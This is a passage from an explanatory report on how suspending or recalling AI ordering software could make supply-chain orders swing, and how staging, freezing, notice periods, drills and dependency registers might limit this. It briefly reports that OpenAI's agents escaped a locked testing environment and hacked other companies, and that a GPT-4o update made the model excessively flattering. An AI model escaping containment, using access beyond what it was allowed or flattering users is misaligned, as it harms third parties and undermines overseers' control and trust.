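If the firm or group controls several stages of the chain, it can withdraw the software from one stage at a time. It would probably do best to start with the shops and work up through the wholesaler and distributor to the factory. Bursts of orders travel up the chain, so each burst would reach only stages where software was still ordering steadily. If the firm or group started at the factory, every later burst would reach stages where people had already taken over. The drawback of starting with the shops is that the upper stages would have to change over after the shops' orders had become less regular. Nobody seems to have tested which sequence works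 better.

Staging by function means stopping some of the software's jobs and keeping others. For example, Alibaba could end automatic ordering at Tmall but still show the forecasts to its purchasing staff.

Staging by authority keeps every function running, but the system only advises and people decide. This is the gentlest form of staging and the easiest to carry out in name only. A buyer with 2,000 recommendations to approve in a morning will approve nearly all of them unread, so the software will still effectively decide what is ordered.

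An alternative to withdrawal is freezing the system, which means keeping it running without retraining or updating it. A frozen model that still receives sales data can respond to a busy week, but not to kinds of demand it has never learned about. Freezing the stock targets as well is more drastic. If the shop's target stays at 16 cases and average sales rise from four a week to five, the shop will be four cases short until somebody changes the target. Freezing causes no burst of orders because nothing replaces the system, but it doesn't address concerns about the system in its present form.

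### Starting where the software left off

Control engineers have a standard method, called bumpless transfer, for replacing one controller with another. A controller is anything that turns measurements into a setting, including a rule that turns stock figures into an order. *A decentralized scalable approach to voltage control of DC islanded microgrids* (2015) points out that a new controller may produce a different output from the one it replaces, so the new one should first follow the old one's output and take over only when the two are similar. The wind turbine controllers in *H∞ Loop-shaping for Power Tracking Control of Wind Turbines* (2025) run in parallel, and at the switch the incoming one starts from the internal state that best fits the turbine's recent inputs and outputs.

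The shop manager could do much the same. For a few weeks before the switch, she works out her own order while the software's order still goes to the wholesaler. If the software orders four cases and she would have ordered 16, she has probably forgotten the 12 in transit, and she finds out before the mistake affects a real order. When she takes over, she starts from the software's target of 16 and raises it by half a case a week to the 20 she prefers. This means ordering 4.5 cases a week for eight weeks, instead of eight cases in the first week if she raised the target all at once.

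She could also decide how much to add to or subtract from last week's order, instead of choosing a new quantity. *Practical Active Disturbance Rejection Control* (2019) demonstrates controllers that calculate only how far to move the current output. They took over from manual operation, and from each other, without a jump in output, even during a disturbance. Last week's order is a poor starting point if it was unusual, so after a large batch or a week with no order, she should start from a recent average.

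Bumpless transfer removes only the jump in orders at the switch. After that, orders depend on the manager's own rule. If she ignores her supply line, she can start from exactly the right order and still overreact to the first busy week.

### Why switching back and forth is dangerous

A system that switches between stable rules can swing without limit, so a firm may not be able to move freely between two ordering rules even if each is stable. *Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time* (Hespanha and Morse, 1999) starts from this known fact. A stable rule may enlarge a disturbance for a while before shrinking it, and badly timed switches can keep each rule in use only while it is enlarging the disturbance.

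The cure is to switch slowly. The dwell time is the minimum interval between switches, and a long enough one guarantees stability. Hespanha and Morse proved that an average is enough. In their condition, the number of switches in any period of length T must be no more than

N₀ + T/τ

where τ is the average dwell time and N₀ allows for an occasional cluster of switches. If τ is large enough, disturbances die out whatever the value of N₀. Their proof is for systems that change continuously, but *Adaptive Control* (2024) gives a similar theorem, for a fixed dwell time, that covers systems that move in steps, such as weekly orders. Della Rossa and Tanwani (2024), in *Converse Lyapunov Results for Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time*, add a warning. An interval that is safe as a strict minimum may not be safe as an average. "Never twice within three months" is therefore a safer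 policy than "once every three months on average".

Repeated switching can also cause trouble more simply, because each switch may change stock targets again. With a four-week lead time, a manager who corrects 40% of any shortfall (α = 0.4) and ignores her supply line has a rule that is only just stable. If she adds four cases to her reserve once, her orders stay between about 2.5 and 5.6 cases a week.

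Now suppose a regulator imposes and lifts a suspension twice, with seven weeks between changes. The manager keeps placing the orders throughout, because the firm doesn't trust the software to stay on, but she holds the extra four cases only while the suspension is in force. Seven weeks is about half the length of her natural cycle, so each change adds to the swing caused by the previous one. Her orders rise above eight cases in week 17, and in week 23 she orders nothing.

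Hespanha and Morse also analyse a rule under which another controller takes over only if it has recently outperformed the current one by a set margin. A firm could apply this rule by restoring its software only after the software's trial forecasts had beaten the managers' by, say, 20% for several months. Without a margin, the firm might keep switching between two methods that were about equally good.

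### Four small steps or one large one

The one-shop model shows roughly how much staging can achieve. A manager takes over from the software, wants eight more cases in reserve, corrects a quarter of any shortfall each week (α = 0.25) and ignores her supply line. Her α is below the stability limit of 0.445 for a four-week lead time, so her swings die out. Customers buy four cases a week throughout. The table compares raising the target by all eight cases at once with raising it two cases at a time.

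| Change in the reserve | Highest weekly order | Most that stock exceeds its target |
|---|---|---|
| Eight cases at once | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| Two cases every week | 6.0 | 2.8 |
| Two cases every four weeks | 4.9 | 0.7 |
| Two cases every eight weeks | 4.5 | 0.6 |

With eight weeks between steps, her orders depart from normal by at most half a case, compared with two cases under abrupt suspension. The swings are a quarter of the size because each step is a quarter of the full change, and swings are proportional to the change as long as orders stay above zero. Eight weeks is also long enough for her orders to return to normal before the next step.

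Weekly steps don't lower the peak. By week 4 the manager has raised her target by the full eight cases and received none of them, so she orders as much as if she had made the change at once. Phasing in a suspension over a month might therefore make little difference to suppliers with a lead time of a month or more, even if the government believed it had been gradual.

A manager who counts her whole supply line needs much less time. With α and β both at 1, a single change makes her order 12 cases in one week. With four weekly steps, she orders six cases a week for four weeks, so her orders again depart from normal by only a quarter as much. A full chain probably needs longer intervals than a single shop, since one swing took 21 weeks on average in Sterman's beer games.

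These figures apply to steps in the stock target. If a retailer instead switches a quarter of its products at a time, each product still goes through the full swing, and only the combined swing across products is smaller.

### When the fallback is unstable

If α rises from 0.25 to 0.5, the manager's rule crosses the limit. After a single change of eight cases, she stops ordering in week 8, as in the earlier example. If she makes the change in four steps, eight weeks apart, her orders stay between 2.9 and 5.6 cases a week for the first 28 weeks. She takes the last step in week 25, and the firm might well conclude that the withdrawal has succeeded.

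But the swings grow by nearly 40% each cycle, and in week 75, almost a year after the last step, she orders nothing for the first time. The eight-week interval helps her because the swings from different steps partly cancel out. Thirteen-week steps are close to her natural cycle of 14 weeks, so the swings add up, and she stops ordering in week 35, before the fourth step. When the fallback is unstable, staging only delays the large swings, and a longer interval between steps can bring them on sooner than a shorter one.

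Shared authority can completely hide the instability until the last step of a staged suspension. Suppose the shop orders a weighted average of what the software and the manager recommend. Both correct half of any shortfall, but the software counts the whole supply line and the manager ignores it. The shop gives the manager's figure a weight of 25%, then 50%, 75% and finally 100%. The first three steps go well. Even at 75%, the averaged order still counts a quarter of the supply line, which is enough to make each peak in stock about half as high as the one before. At 100%, each peak is nearly 40% higher than the one before.

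Before choosing a schedule, a firm has to make the manual fallback stable by getting its buyers to count stock already on order or to correct shortfalls more slowly. It also has to test the fallback on its own. Putting a few products under full manual control for six months would reveal more than putting the whole range under partial control. A short drill needn't do lasting damage even if the fallback is unstable, provided the software has time to stabilise stock levels afterwards. *A general stability criterion for switched linear systems* (2009) shows that a system can be stable overall while spending more time under unstable rules than stable ones, if it switches between them in the right way.

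### What firms do before a known date

A staged suspension usually comes with a timetable, and firms that know the timetable can act early. Tariffs give the best evidence of how they might react, although the motive to buy early is stronger before a tariff. The U.S. Census Bureau and U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *U.S. International Trade in Goods and Services, April 2025* (2025) puts American goods imports at $293 billion in December 2024 and $347 billion in March 2025, just before broad new tariffs. In April they fell by 20% to $278 billion, almost exactly the monthly average for July to November 2024. Over the first quarter, importers had brought in about $170 billion more than they would have at that average. (These are seasonally adjusted figures, which the agencies have since revised.)

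Ordinary retailers may have contributed little to this. Pharmaceuticals and finished metal shapes, a category that includes gold bars, accounted for more than 60% of April's fall. Stockpiling also may not explain the whole surge. In *Tariffs, Investment, and the Missing Trade Collapse*, Ferrante, Prestipino and colleagues (2026) partly attribute the rise in American imports in 2025, despite the tariffs, to a boom in AI investment.

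Firm-level records from an earlier round of tariffs are more convincing. In *Tariff Front-Running*, Carreras-Valle and Lee (2026) matched shipping records to the accounts of 5,776 American importers. The government opened formal investigations about a year before it imposed the tariffs of 2018 and 2019, so firms had warning. Their imports and stocks began to rise four quarters ahead and peaked just before the tariffs took effect. Imports then fell sharply. Firms also bought more of the same products from countries that the tariffs didn't cover. By analogy, buyers facing a suspension by region might move orders to suppliers whose software was still running, and strain those suppliers as Asahi's customers strained its rivals.

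Firms seem to react most strongly to announced tariffs on goods they can't easily replace. *Did Importers Try to Front-Run Recent Tariffs on China?* (Cook and Dzholos, 2025) reports that imports of Chinese batteries for electric vehicles rose by 15% after the United States announced further tariffs on China in May 2024. Postponing tariffs prolongs the stockpiling. The Center for Global Development notes that pauses in the American tariffs in April and July 2025 let importers keep stockpiling goods from countries other than China.

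Stock exchanges have a similar problem with circuit breakers, which halt trading after a steep fall. Economists have argued that traders who see a halt coming may sell at once to avoid being trapped, and so help cause the halt. They call this the magnet effect. China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker in January 2016 and dropped it within a week, after it had ended trading early on two days. Prices might have fallen anyway. A rule that automatically suspended ordering software when orders became too volatile could have the same flaw, because nervous buyers would order more as the threshold approached.

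Early buying has benefits too. In Carreras-Valle and Lee's model, when an expected tariff takes effect, output is 6% higher and prices are 1% lower than after a surprise tariff, because firms can draw on the stock they have built up. But imports respond about twice as strongly. If the same holds for a suspension, advance notice would protect consumers but make suppliers' orders swing more.

### Other costs of going slowly

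During a staged withdrawal, some of a wholesaler's customers order by software and others by hand. This adds to coordination risk throughout the transition, because an order for eight cases instead of four may mean only that the shop has just switched. Each shop can remedy this by telling its suppliers when it will switch and how much extra stock it wants. A wholesaler who knows that four of the eight cases are a one-off purchase can leave them out of her forecast. If a firm announces its plans publicly, everyone learns when to stockpile, so it may prefer to inform its direct suppliers privately.

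A more serious objection to staging is that it keeps the software running when the software itself is dangerous. With four equal steps eight weeks apart, three-quarters of the system runs for the first eight weeks, half for the next eight, and a quarter for the last eight, which is equivalent to 12 weeks of full operation. If the harm is proportional to use, as with a forecast that is always a little too high, staging is worthwhile only if the smaller swings prevent more harm than those 12 weeks would cause. If an attacker could do the damage through any single copy, the firm is exposed for all 24 weeks and should switch everything off at once.

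A firm can stop the software abruptly without causing a jump in orders if it saves the software's stock targets and list of goods on order every night. Staff can then begin the next morning from where the software stopped. Saving these records costs almost nothing, but the firm has to start doing it before the emergency.

### Italy's month without ChatGPT

Italy's suspension of ChatGPT in 2023 is an example of abrupt withdrawal across a whole country. On 30 March, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy through ChatGPT, with effect as soon as the company received the order. The authority had found no proper legal basis for using personal data to train the system, and no check on users' ages (Liguori and Foco, 2023, *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation*). OpenAI blocked access in Italy and restored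 it four weeks later, on 28 April.

Researchers measured the effect on programmers by comparing activity in Italy and other European countries on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) first reported that, among more than 8,000 users, those affiliated with an organisation became about 50% less likely to release a finished version of their software in the first two working days, and then recovered. Their total activity showed no clear change.

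*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which replaced the earlier paper, covered more than 36,000 users and reached different results. It found no systematic change in experienced programmers' overall output, only a small decline in routine work such as fixing bugs. Less experienced programmers produced more and better work without ChatGPT. They were about 10% more likely to be active in the first two working days, and the difference then shrank.

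Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, found nearly the opposite for beginners. They followed 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal for 16 weeks, from eight weeks before the ban to four weeks after it. Output in Italy fell 6.4% during the ban. Among the newest quarter of users, it fell 15.2% and hadn't fully recovered four weeks after access returned. More experienced users showed no significant change.

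Kreitmeir and Raschky measured whether people did any work on a given day, over four working days, while Bonabi and colleagues measured how much they did each week. A beginner could log on more often and still finish less. The length of the studies can't fully explain the difference in results, because Bonabi and colleagues found a drop in overall output even in the first week. Their data are better for judging a suspension that lasts weeks, but the size of the effect on beginners remains uncertain.

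Overall output showed no sign of oscillation and returned to its earlier level after the ban ended, without overshooting it. This isn't surprising, because a drop in one programmer's output doesn't send a burst of orders to another. ChatGPT was also only four months old, and few people could have forgotten how to work without it in that time. The ban is better evidence about the steady state after a withdrawal than about the transient, and it suggests a modest average loss that may fall mainly on the least experienced.

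People also got around the ban. Kreitmeir and Raschky found that Italians quickly increased their use of tools for bypassing internet blocks. Planners under pressure might likewise get around a suspension by pasting sales figures into a chatbot at home. Some orders would then still depend on AI, but the firm would have no record of which ones.

Italy's data protection authority staged the conditions for ChatGPT's return, but the service was both withdrawn and restored all at once. The authority's statement *ChatGPT* (Garante privacy, 2023) gave OpenAI until 30 April to meet its main demands, such as clearer information for users and a way to object to the use of their data. An information campaign was due by 15 May and an age verification system by 30 September.

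### Starting the software again

Restarting an ordering system can also set off a transient. If the manager has been keeping a target of 20 cases and the software returns with a target of 16, the software orders nothing in the first week. The wholesaler, who had a burst of orders to fill at the start of the suspension, now faces a gap in orders.

Orders placed by hand are a greater danger. If 12 cases ordered by telephone are on the way but nobody has entered them in the system, the software will order another 12. Even with a perfect ordering rule, incomplete records cause the same over-ordering as a manager who forgets her supply line. Staff therefore need to record every open order before the restart, and should cancel any waiting requests that the software will generate again.

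The sales history from the manual period causes a slower error. Suppose the shop ran out of beer for three of the last ten weeks. Its customers wanted four cases every week, but it sold four in seven of those weeks and none in the other three. Software that uses a ten-week average will forecast 2.8 cases a week and set a target of 11.2, when the right target is 16. The shop will then hold too little stock and may run out again, which would seem to confirm the low forecast.

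Records can also overstate demand. Suppose another shop never ran out, sold four cases every week and added eight to its reserve during the same ten weeks. Its wholesaler's records would show average orders of 4.8 cases a week, so the wholesaler's software would set a target of 19.2 cases instead of 16. Customers at both shops wanted four cases a week throughout, so the suspension caused both errors.

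The tariff surge shows how large such errors can be. *Racing Against Tariffs* (De Soyres, Goernemann and Machol, 2025) warns that the jump in exports to the United States in early 2025 mostly reflected a change in timing, not lasting demand, and could give a misleading picture of the exporting economies. Forecasting American goods imports for April 2025 from the average of the previous three months would have given a figure 21% too high.

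A firm can limit the damage by marking the manual period in its data from the first day. For weeks when a product was out of stock, the firm can estimate what customers would have bought or leave those weeks out. For the shop that ran out of beer, averaging the seven remaining weeks gives the correct figure of four. The firm also needs to mark clearance sales and one-off purchases of extra stock.

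The firm also has to choose which version of the model to bring back. The version from before the suspension was not trained on the distorted records, but after six months it may miss real changes in demand. A retrained version can reflect those changes, but it may also reproduce the distortions. The firm can run both for a few weeks without letting either place orders and compare their forecasts with what customers buy. It can then return control to the more accurate version, one product at a time, starting from the managers' latest orders.

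## What pause policies would switch off, and on what terms

A firm needs a fallback only if somebody stops software it already uses, and most proposals to pause AI would not do that. People use "pause" for policies that stop quite different activities.

| What stops | Example | Effect on ordering software already in use |
|---|---|---|
| Training stronger models | OpenAI's pause in training after a security breach in 2026 | None at first, though upgrades arrive later |
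| Using a strong model to build the next one | Anthropic's 14-day waiting period | None |
| Releasing new systems | Withdrawal under the EU's AI Act | None, though new customers can't get the system |
| Running a system already in use | Recall under the EU's AI Act; Italy's ban on ChatGPT | It stops |
| Buying from one provider | The US government's ban on Anthropic's models | It stops if it uses that provider's models, but rival models remain available |

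### Pauses in development

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing "the frontier of automated AI development" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). As thezvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the letter asks for preparations, not a slowdown now. If governments later used the tools, they would slow research on new models, while Tmall's ordering network would keep buying stock.

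Other, more urgent appeals also concern development. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, called in June for a global agreement to slow or temporarily pause work on new frontier models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026). In a statement on the New York State Assembly website (2026), the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws urged the companies to agree among themselves on a pacing framework.

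Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), takes a narrower position in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" but wants to slow it down. He proposes legislation on risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside the companies, limits on how fast AI can improve AI, and the overall pace of development. The limits on AI improving AI would make a company wait before using a new model to help build the next. Amodei suggests a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic has adopted 14 days for itself, according to Parekh (2026) in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*. The company has also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. A retailer could still use a newly released model to plan its orders throughout the waiting period.

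In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two other companies. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident forced the company to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A training pause like this doesn't switch off the models that customers already have.

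A long training pause would affect supply chains slowly, as freezing a model would. But if buyers took the pause as a sign that a ban on running systems would follow, some would probably start building stock.

### Recall under the EU AI Act

European authorities can act against AI systems already in use. Article 3 of the AI Act defines a recall as getting a system back from users, taking it out of service or disabling it, so a recall would force a retailer using the system onto its fallback. A withdrawal would not, because it only keeps a system from reaching the market.

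Under Article 79, if a national authority finds that a risky AI system breaks the Act's rules, it must require the company responsible to correct, withdraw or recall the system. The authority sets a deadline of at most 15 working days. If the company fails to act adequately, the authority can itself restrict or recall the system. Article 82 lets authorities demand measures against a high-risk system that follows the rules but is still dangerous, and sets no maximum deadline. For general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, Article 93 lets the European Commission ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

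A manager who ignored her supply line would gain little from phasing in a new stock target over fifteen working days, because those three weeks are shorter than the beer game's lead time.

Other articles give companies the decision. Providers of high-risk systems must correct, withdraw, disable or recall any that break the rules (Article 20). Firms that use such a system must suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a risk (Article 26). Article 14 requires a way for people to halt the system "in a safe state", for example with a stop button. For a machine, a safe state usually means standing still. But an ordering system that stops places no orders, as happened when calls failed in Amar's experiment. Regulators would therefore need to define a different safe state for ordering software, such as repeating recent normal orders.

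These duties don't apply yet because the EU's Digital Omnibus, which amended the Act, postponed Chapter III, sections 1 to 3, including Articles 14, 20 and 26. The Omnibus was in force by late July 2026, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those inside regulated products. The Act's general start date is still 2 August 2026, including for the full enforcement role of the EU's AI Office, as ComplexDiscovery notes. Authorities can therefore already order a recall under Article 79, but few high-risk requirements apply until the end of 2027. The Act's prohibitions already apply, and two new ones took effect on 2 December 2026, according to AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*.

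Most ordering software would probably fall outside the high-risk category. In critical infrastructure, such as water, gas and electricity supply, the Act's list covers safety components, and a supermarket's replenishment system isn't one. The Act is more likely to disrupt ordering through the recall of a general-purpose model, which could stop planning assistants within a few days at every European firm that relied on that model.

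### Preparing to take back a model

*Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) gives an early account of what an AI developer should do if a model proves dangerous after its release, drawing on how companies respond to cyberattacks. The developer could restrict certain users, limit how often people can use the model, remove particular capabilities or, at the extreme, shut the model down. The paper advises developers to keep control over access, have teams and plans ready, and agree with customers beforehand that such corrections might happen. A partial correction could disrupt a supply chain much less than a shutdown. For example, if the danger came from a model's ability to act on other computers, the developer could remove that ability and let retailers keep using the model's forecasts.

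Their framework doesn't cover models that anyone can download, because the developer can't take back the copies. A developer may also be unable to withdraw a commercial model. Anthropic cannot "access, alter, or shut down" a Claude model once it is running on the Pentagon's systems, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Only the Pentagon or its contractors can stop it.

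California's legislature then passed SB 1047 in 2024, which would have required developers of the largest AI models to be able to promptly shut down every copy they controlled. Developers would also have had to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure, a more general form of the concern about supply chains. The governor vetoed the bill, and the state's later AI safety law, SB 53, has no shutdown requirement.

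Developers have used milder corrections. In April 2025, OpenAI found that an update had made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering, and it restored the previous version within days. The rollback was easy because OpenAI had been running that version until the week before.

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, propose a much wider capability, an "Off Switch" made up of technical, legal and institutional arrangements that would let countries jointly restrict dangerous AI development and deployment. They favour building it first and later using it for an international halt to frontier AI activities. Their target is the most advanced AI, so a halt needn't affect older forecasting programs. But if governments enforced it by switching off whole data centres, they would also stop any ordinary forecasting software that ran there.

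### The order to stop using Claude

The American government's ban on Anthropic is the closest recent case to an order that switches off AI already in use. Anthropic had refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. On 27 February 2026, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology immediately, but gave the Pentagon and similar users six months to phase it out. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, also barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic and said he would designate the company a "supply chain risk", which here means a risk of sabotage to the military's computer systems.

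The order produced abrupt and staged suspensions at the same time. The General Services Administration, which buys technology for other agencies, announced on the first day that it would suspend Claude on its shared AI platform. The government's personnel office immediately blocked access, and Claude was gone from the Treasury's systems within a week. On 2 March, three days after the order, health department officials told staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives".

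The Pentagon took much longer. Hegseth's six-month deadline would have fallen on 27 August. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that a memo in early March set a limit of 180 days, which moved the deadline to 2 September, and that a nearly identical memo on 2 April restarted the count, which moved it to 29 September. About two-thirds of the work was finished by June, according to MeriTalk, and about 90% by 10 September, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). The first two-thirds therefore took about four months and the next quarter about three, which may mean that the Pentagon left the hardest systems until last.

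In October, Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the software company Palantir, said the Pentagon had already replaced Claude with no operational impact. Claude had been part of Palantir's Maven system, which the military uses to analyse intelligence and plan strikes. The replacements include models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, according to *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI* (Stan, 2026). Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters that some Maven users preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT. Both men had reasons to describe the change as a success, and neither gave any measurements.

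Even if they are right, the Pentagon's experience can't show what happens when a whole industry loses AI, because the Pentagon replaced one advanced AI model with others rather than going back to people or older software. It does suggest that a ban on one provider needn't be very disruptive if the user has several months to switch and good competitors to choose from. Michael also called the Pentagon's earlier reliance on a single model a mistake, whatever one thought of the dispute with Anthropic.

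Replacing the model may not be enough. One official told Vincent that they could do as much in 20 minutes at home with a personal Claude subscription as in four hours on government systems. The official blamed the government platform, which couldn't run agents or work inside an email inbox. This is one person's estimate, but it fits the idea that a fallback's value depends partly on what it can connect to. A retailer with a good spare forecasting model would still struggle if its staff had to copy every order into the purchasing system by hand.

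### The argument for caution

The case for withdrawing deployed AI gradually has five premises:

1. The suspended systems steady supply chains.
2. The fallback is worse or slower.
3. Many firms would switch together.
4. The resulting swings would be costly.
5. Staging and buffers would reduce them.

The evidence that software steadies orders is stronger for simple rules than for the newest AI. In Joo and colleagues' tests, language models produced smooth orders but cost more than a fixed order-up-to rule, and the smaller models in Amar's tests amplified demand many times over. Suspending only advanced AI might therefore remove little of what steadies orders, or even remove a source of swings. This objection is serious, but the argument can still hold, because the changeover itself can disturb a supply chain whether or not the software had been steadying it.

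The main reason to doubt that the fallback would be much worse is that firms could return to older software. Alibaba's previous systems held only about two more days of stock for domestic products than their replacement, and a firm that still had such a program working might barely notice the change. Marks and Spencer's waste after its cyberattack came from doing the work by hand, which a planned suspension could largely avoid. Whether firms could use their older software depends on how a government words its order. The AI Act defines an AI system as one that infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions, which covers many machine-learning forecasts much older than chatbots. The Commission's 2025 guidelines exclude very simple predictors, such as the average of past data. An order that used this definition would probably let the beer game shop keep its ten-week average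 but might take away Alibaba's older forecasting program.

For now, the weakest premise is that many firms would switch together. Most of the pauses under discussion leave deployed systems running, and few firms have given AI much authority over their orders. A ban on one provider would affect only its customers, many of whom could move to a competitor. Even when the President gave every agency the same instruction on the same afternoon, some stopped using Claude that day and the Pentagon took about seven months. A sudden recall of a widely used model could still make many firms switch at nearly the same time, which will become more likely if agents spread as fast as Gartner predicts.

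The cost of the swings is also uncertain. The largest swings on record come from a classroom game and from the collapse of Lehman Brothers, when a recession was also reducing demand. The rough calculation from Tmall's figures gives a rise of only about 7% in a supplier's orders if a single firm switches, which a supplier used to ordinary sales promotions could presumably handle. The argument is therefore strongest for long supply chains where several stages depend on AI, and such chains are probably still rare.

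Some experiments and mathematical results support staging and buffers, but neither always works. Staging doesn't cure an unstable fallback, and announcing a date can set off early buying. Staging also leaves a dangerous system running for longer. Suppose that withdrawing a system over 24 weeks instead of overnight would avoid £100 million of disruption, and that an attacker could use any remaining copy to do £100 billion of damage. Staging would be worthwhile only if the chance of an attack in those 24 weeks was below 0.1%, or about one in 24,000 a week. If the possible damage was £1 billion, the threshold would be 10%. Nobody can accurately estimate probabilities as small as one in 24,000, so if the hazard is severe enough, a government would be right to stop the system at once and accept the swings.

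A conclusion that depends on several plausible premises can still be doubtful. If each of the five premises had an 80% chance of being true, given the ones before it, all five would be true only about a third of the time. Those odds are enough to justify cheap precautions, such as saving the software's stock targets every night, but the case for making every firm hold three extra weeks of stock is much weaker.

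### Terms for a suspension

A government that did decide to suspend deployed AI would have to choose the terms.

Exemptions can keep the most important systems running. Reuters' *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026) reports that the Pentagon would consider them only for mission-critical national security work with "no viable alternative", and that applicants had to submit a plan for reducing the risks. Only the Pentagon's chief information officer could grant them, according to CBS News. That might work for one department but not for an economy. If 500 firms applied and one official could review five applications a day, the last firm would wait 100 working days for an answer.

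The "no viable alternative" test also rewards firms that never prepared one. A retailer that had paid to maintain its old forecasting program would have to switch to it, while a competitor that had neglected its own could keep using AI. To avoid this, a government could make exemptions short and require each exempt firm to build a fallback in the meantime. Exempt firms might also draw orders away from the others, as Asahi's rivals did. These concerns are inferences, since the Pentagon's rules don't show how exemptions would affect competing firms.

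Freezing a system instead of removing it avoids a burst of orders. The district court found that a deployed Claude model is static and that Anthropic can update it only by replacing it with a new model. For a language model like this, a freeze just means not installing the next version. A forecasting program that retrains every night would need its retraining turned off. The case for freezing is based on how ordering rules work, not on any trial, and it applies only when the danger lies in future versions. A government that thinks the current model is dangerous has to remove it.

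Notice periods have better support. Four steps eight weeks apart take 24 weeks, so they would just fit into the Pentagon's 180 days. A stock build-up spread over 26 weeks would raise the beer game factory's output by about 15%, while the same build-up over the AI Act's 15 working days would more than double output. Six months is therefore a reasonable starting point for a hazard that isn't urgent, though that figure is partly a guess because real lead times range from a day to more than a year. Longer notice also gives firms more time to buy early, as importers did before tariffs, and a deadline that keeps moving, as the Pentagon's did, could prolong the stockpiling.

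Fallback drills are probably the best value. The evidence that practice helps comes from Fu and Gonzalez's beer game players, not real buyers, but a drill would also reveal problems that no simulation includes, such as a missing password or a buyer who has left. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required financial firms to have exit plans for outside technology services that support critical functions, and to test those plans sufficiently. A similar rule for large distributors of food and medicine would be a modest extension, though nobody has shown that it would make their orders steadier.

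Drills could also let researchers measure for the first time whether orders swing when people take over from software, if firms recorded their orders, stock and supply lines for a few months before and after a drill. The regulator would have to collect data from suppliers too, because a swing can be small at the shop and large at the factory.

If organizations reported which AI systems they depend on, a government would know which suspensions were likely to cause trouble. The health department's instruction to staff suggests it didn't have a full list of its own dependencies when the ban on Claude began. Some uses are indirect. Anthropic told the court that six agencies had ended contracts or stopped using its technology and that ten more had contracts or used it through third parties, according to FedScoop. A retailer might buy planning software without knowing which language model it uses.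 The Digital Operational Resilience Act requires financial firms to keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers, and a register for supply chains could be modelled on it.

The most useful entries in the register would be the share of orders that software places without a person's approval, the model and provider behind that software, and the number of orders the fallback can place in a day. A regulator could then see whether one supplier's customers all relied on the same model. The American case shows why this information is needed, but it is an inference that having it would reduce swings. The register would also need protection, because it would show an attacker which systems to target.

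Restart conditions matter because a suspension can end as suddenly as it began. A judge paused the ban on Claude on 26 March, and the General Services Administration then said it was restoring Anthropic's technology to its earlier status, four weeks after the removal (GSA, 2026). The same judge permanently blocked the government's actions against Anthropic on 27 August. On 25 September, a different court voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's exclusion of the company under another law (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Anthropic has asked that court to reconsider, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably rehear the case.

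Courts can switch a chatbot off and on without much harm, because it has no orders in transit. If a wholesaler switched its ordering system after every ruling, it could set off a new swing in orders before the last one had died out. The mathematics of switched systems supports a minimum interval between changes, but nobody has worked out how long it should be for a real supply chain. A government could let firms keep their fallback for a fixed period after a ban ends, and require them to enter all open orders in the software before restarting it. Courts can't promise to rule at convenient intervals, so when a ruling allows a firm to use the software again, the firm would also need the freedom to wait until its orders are steady.
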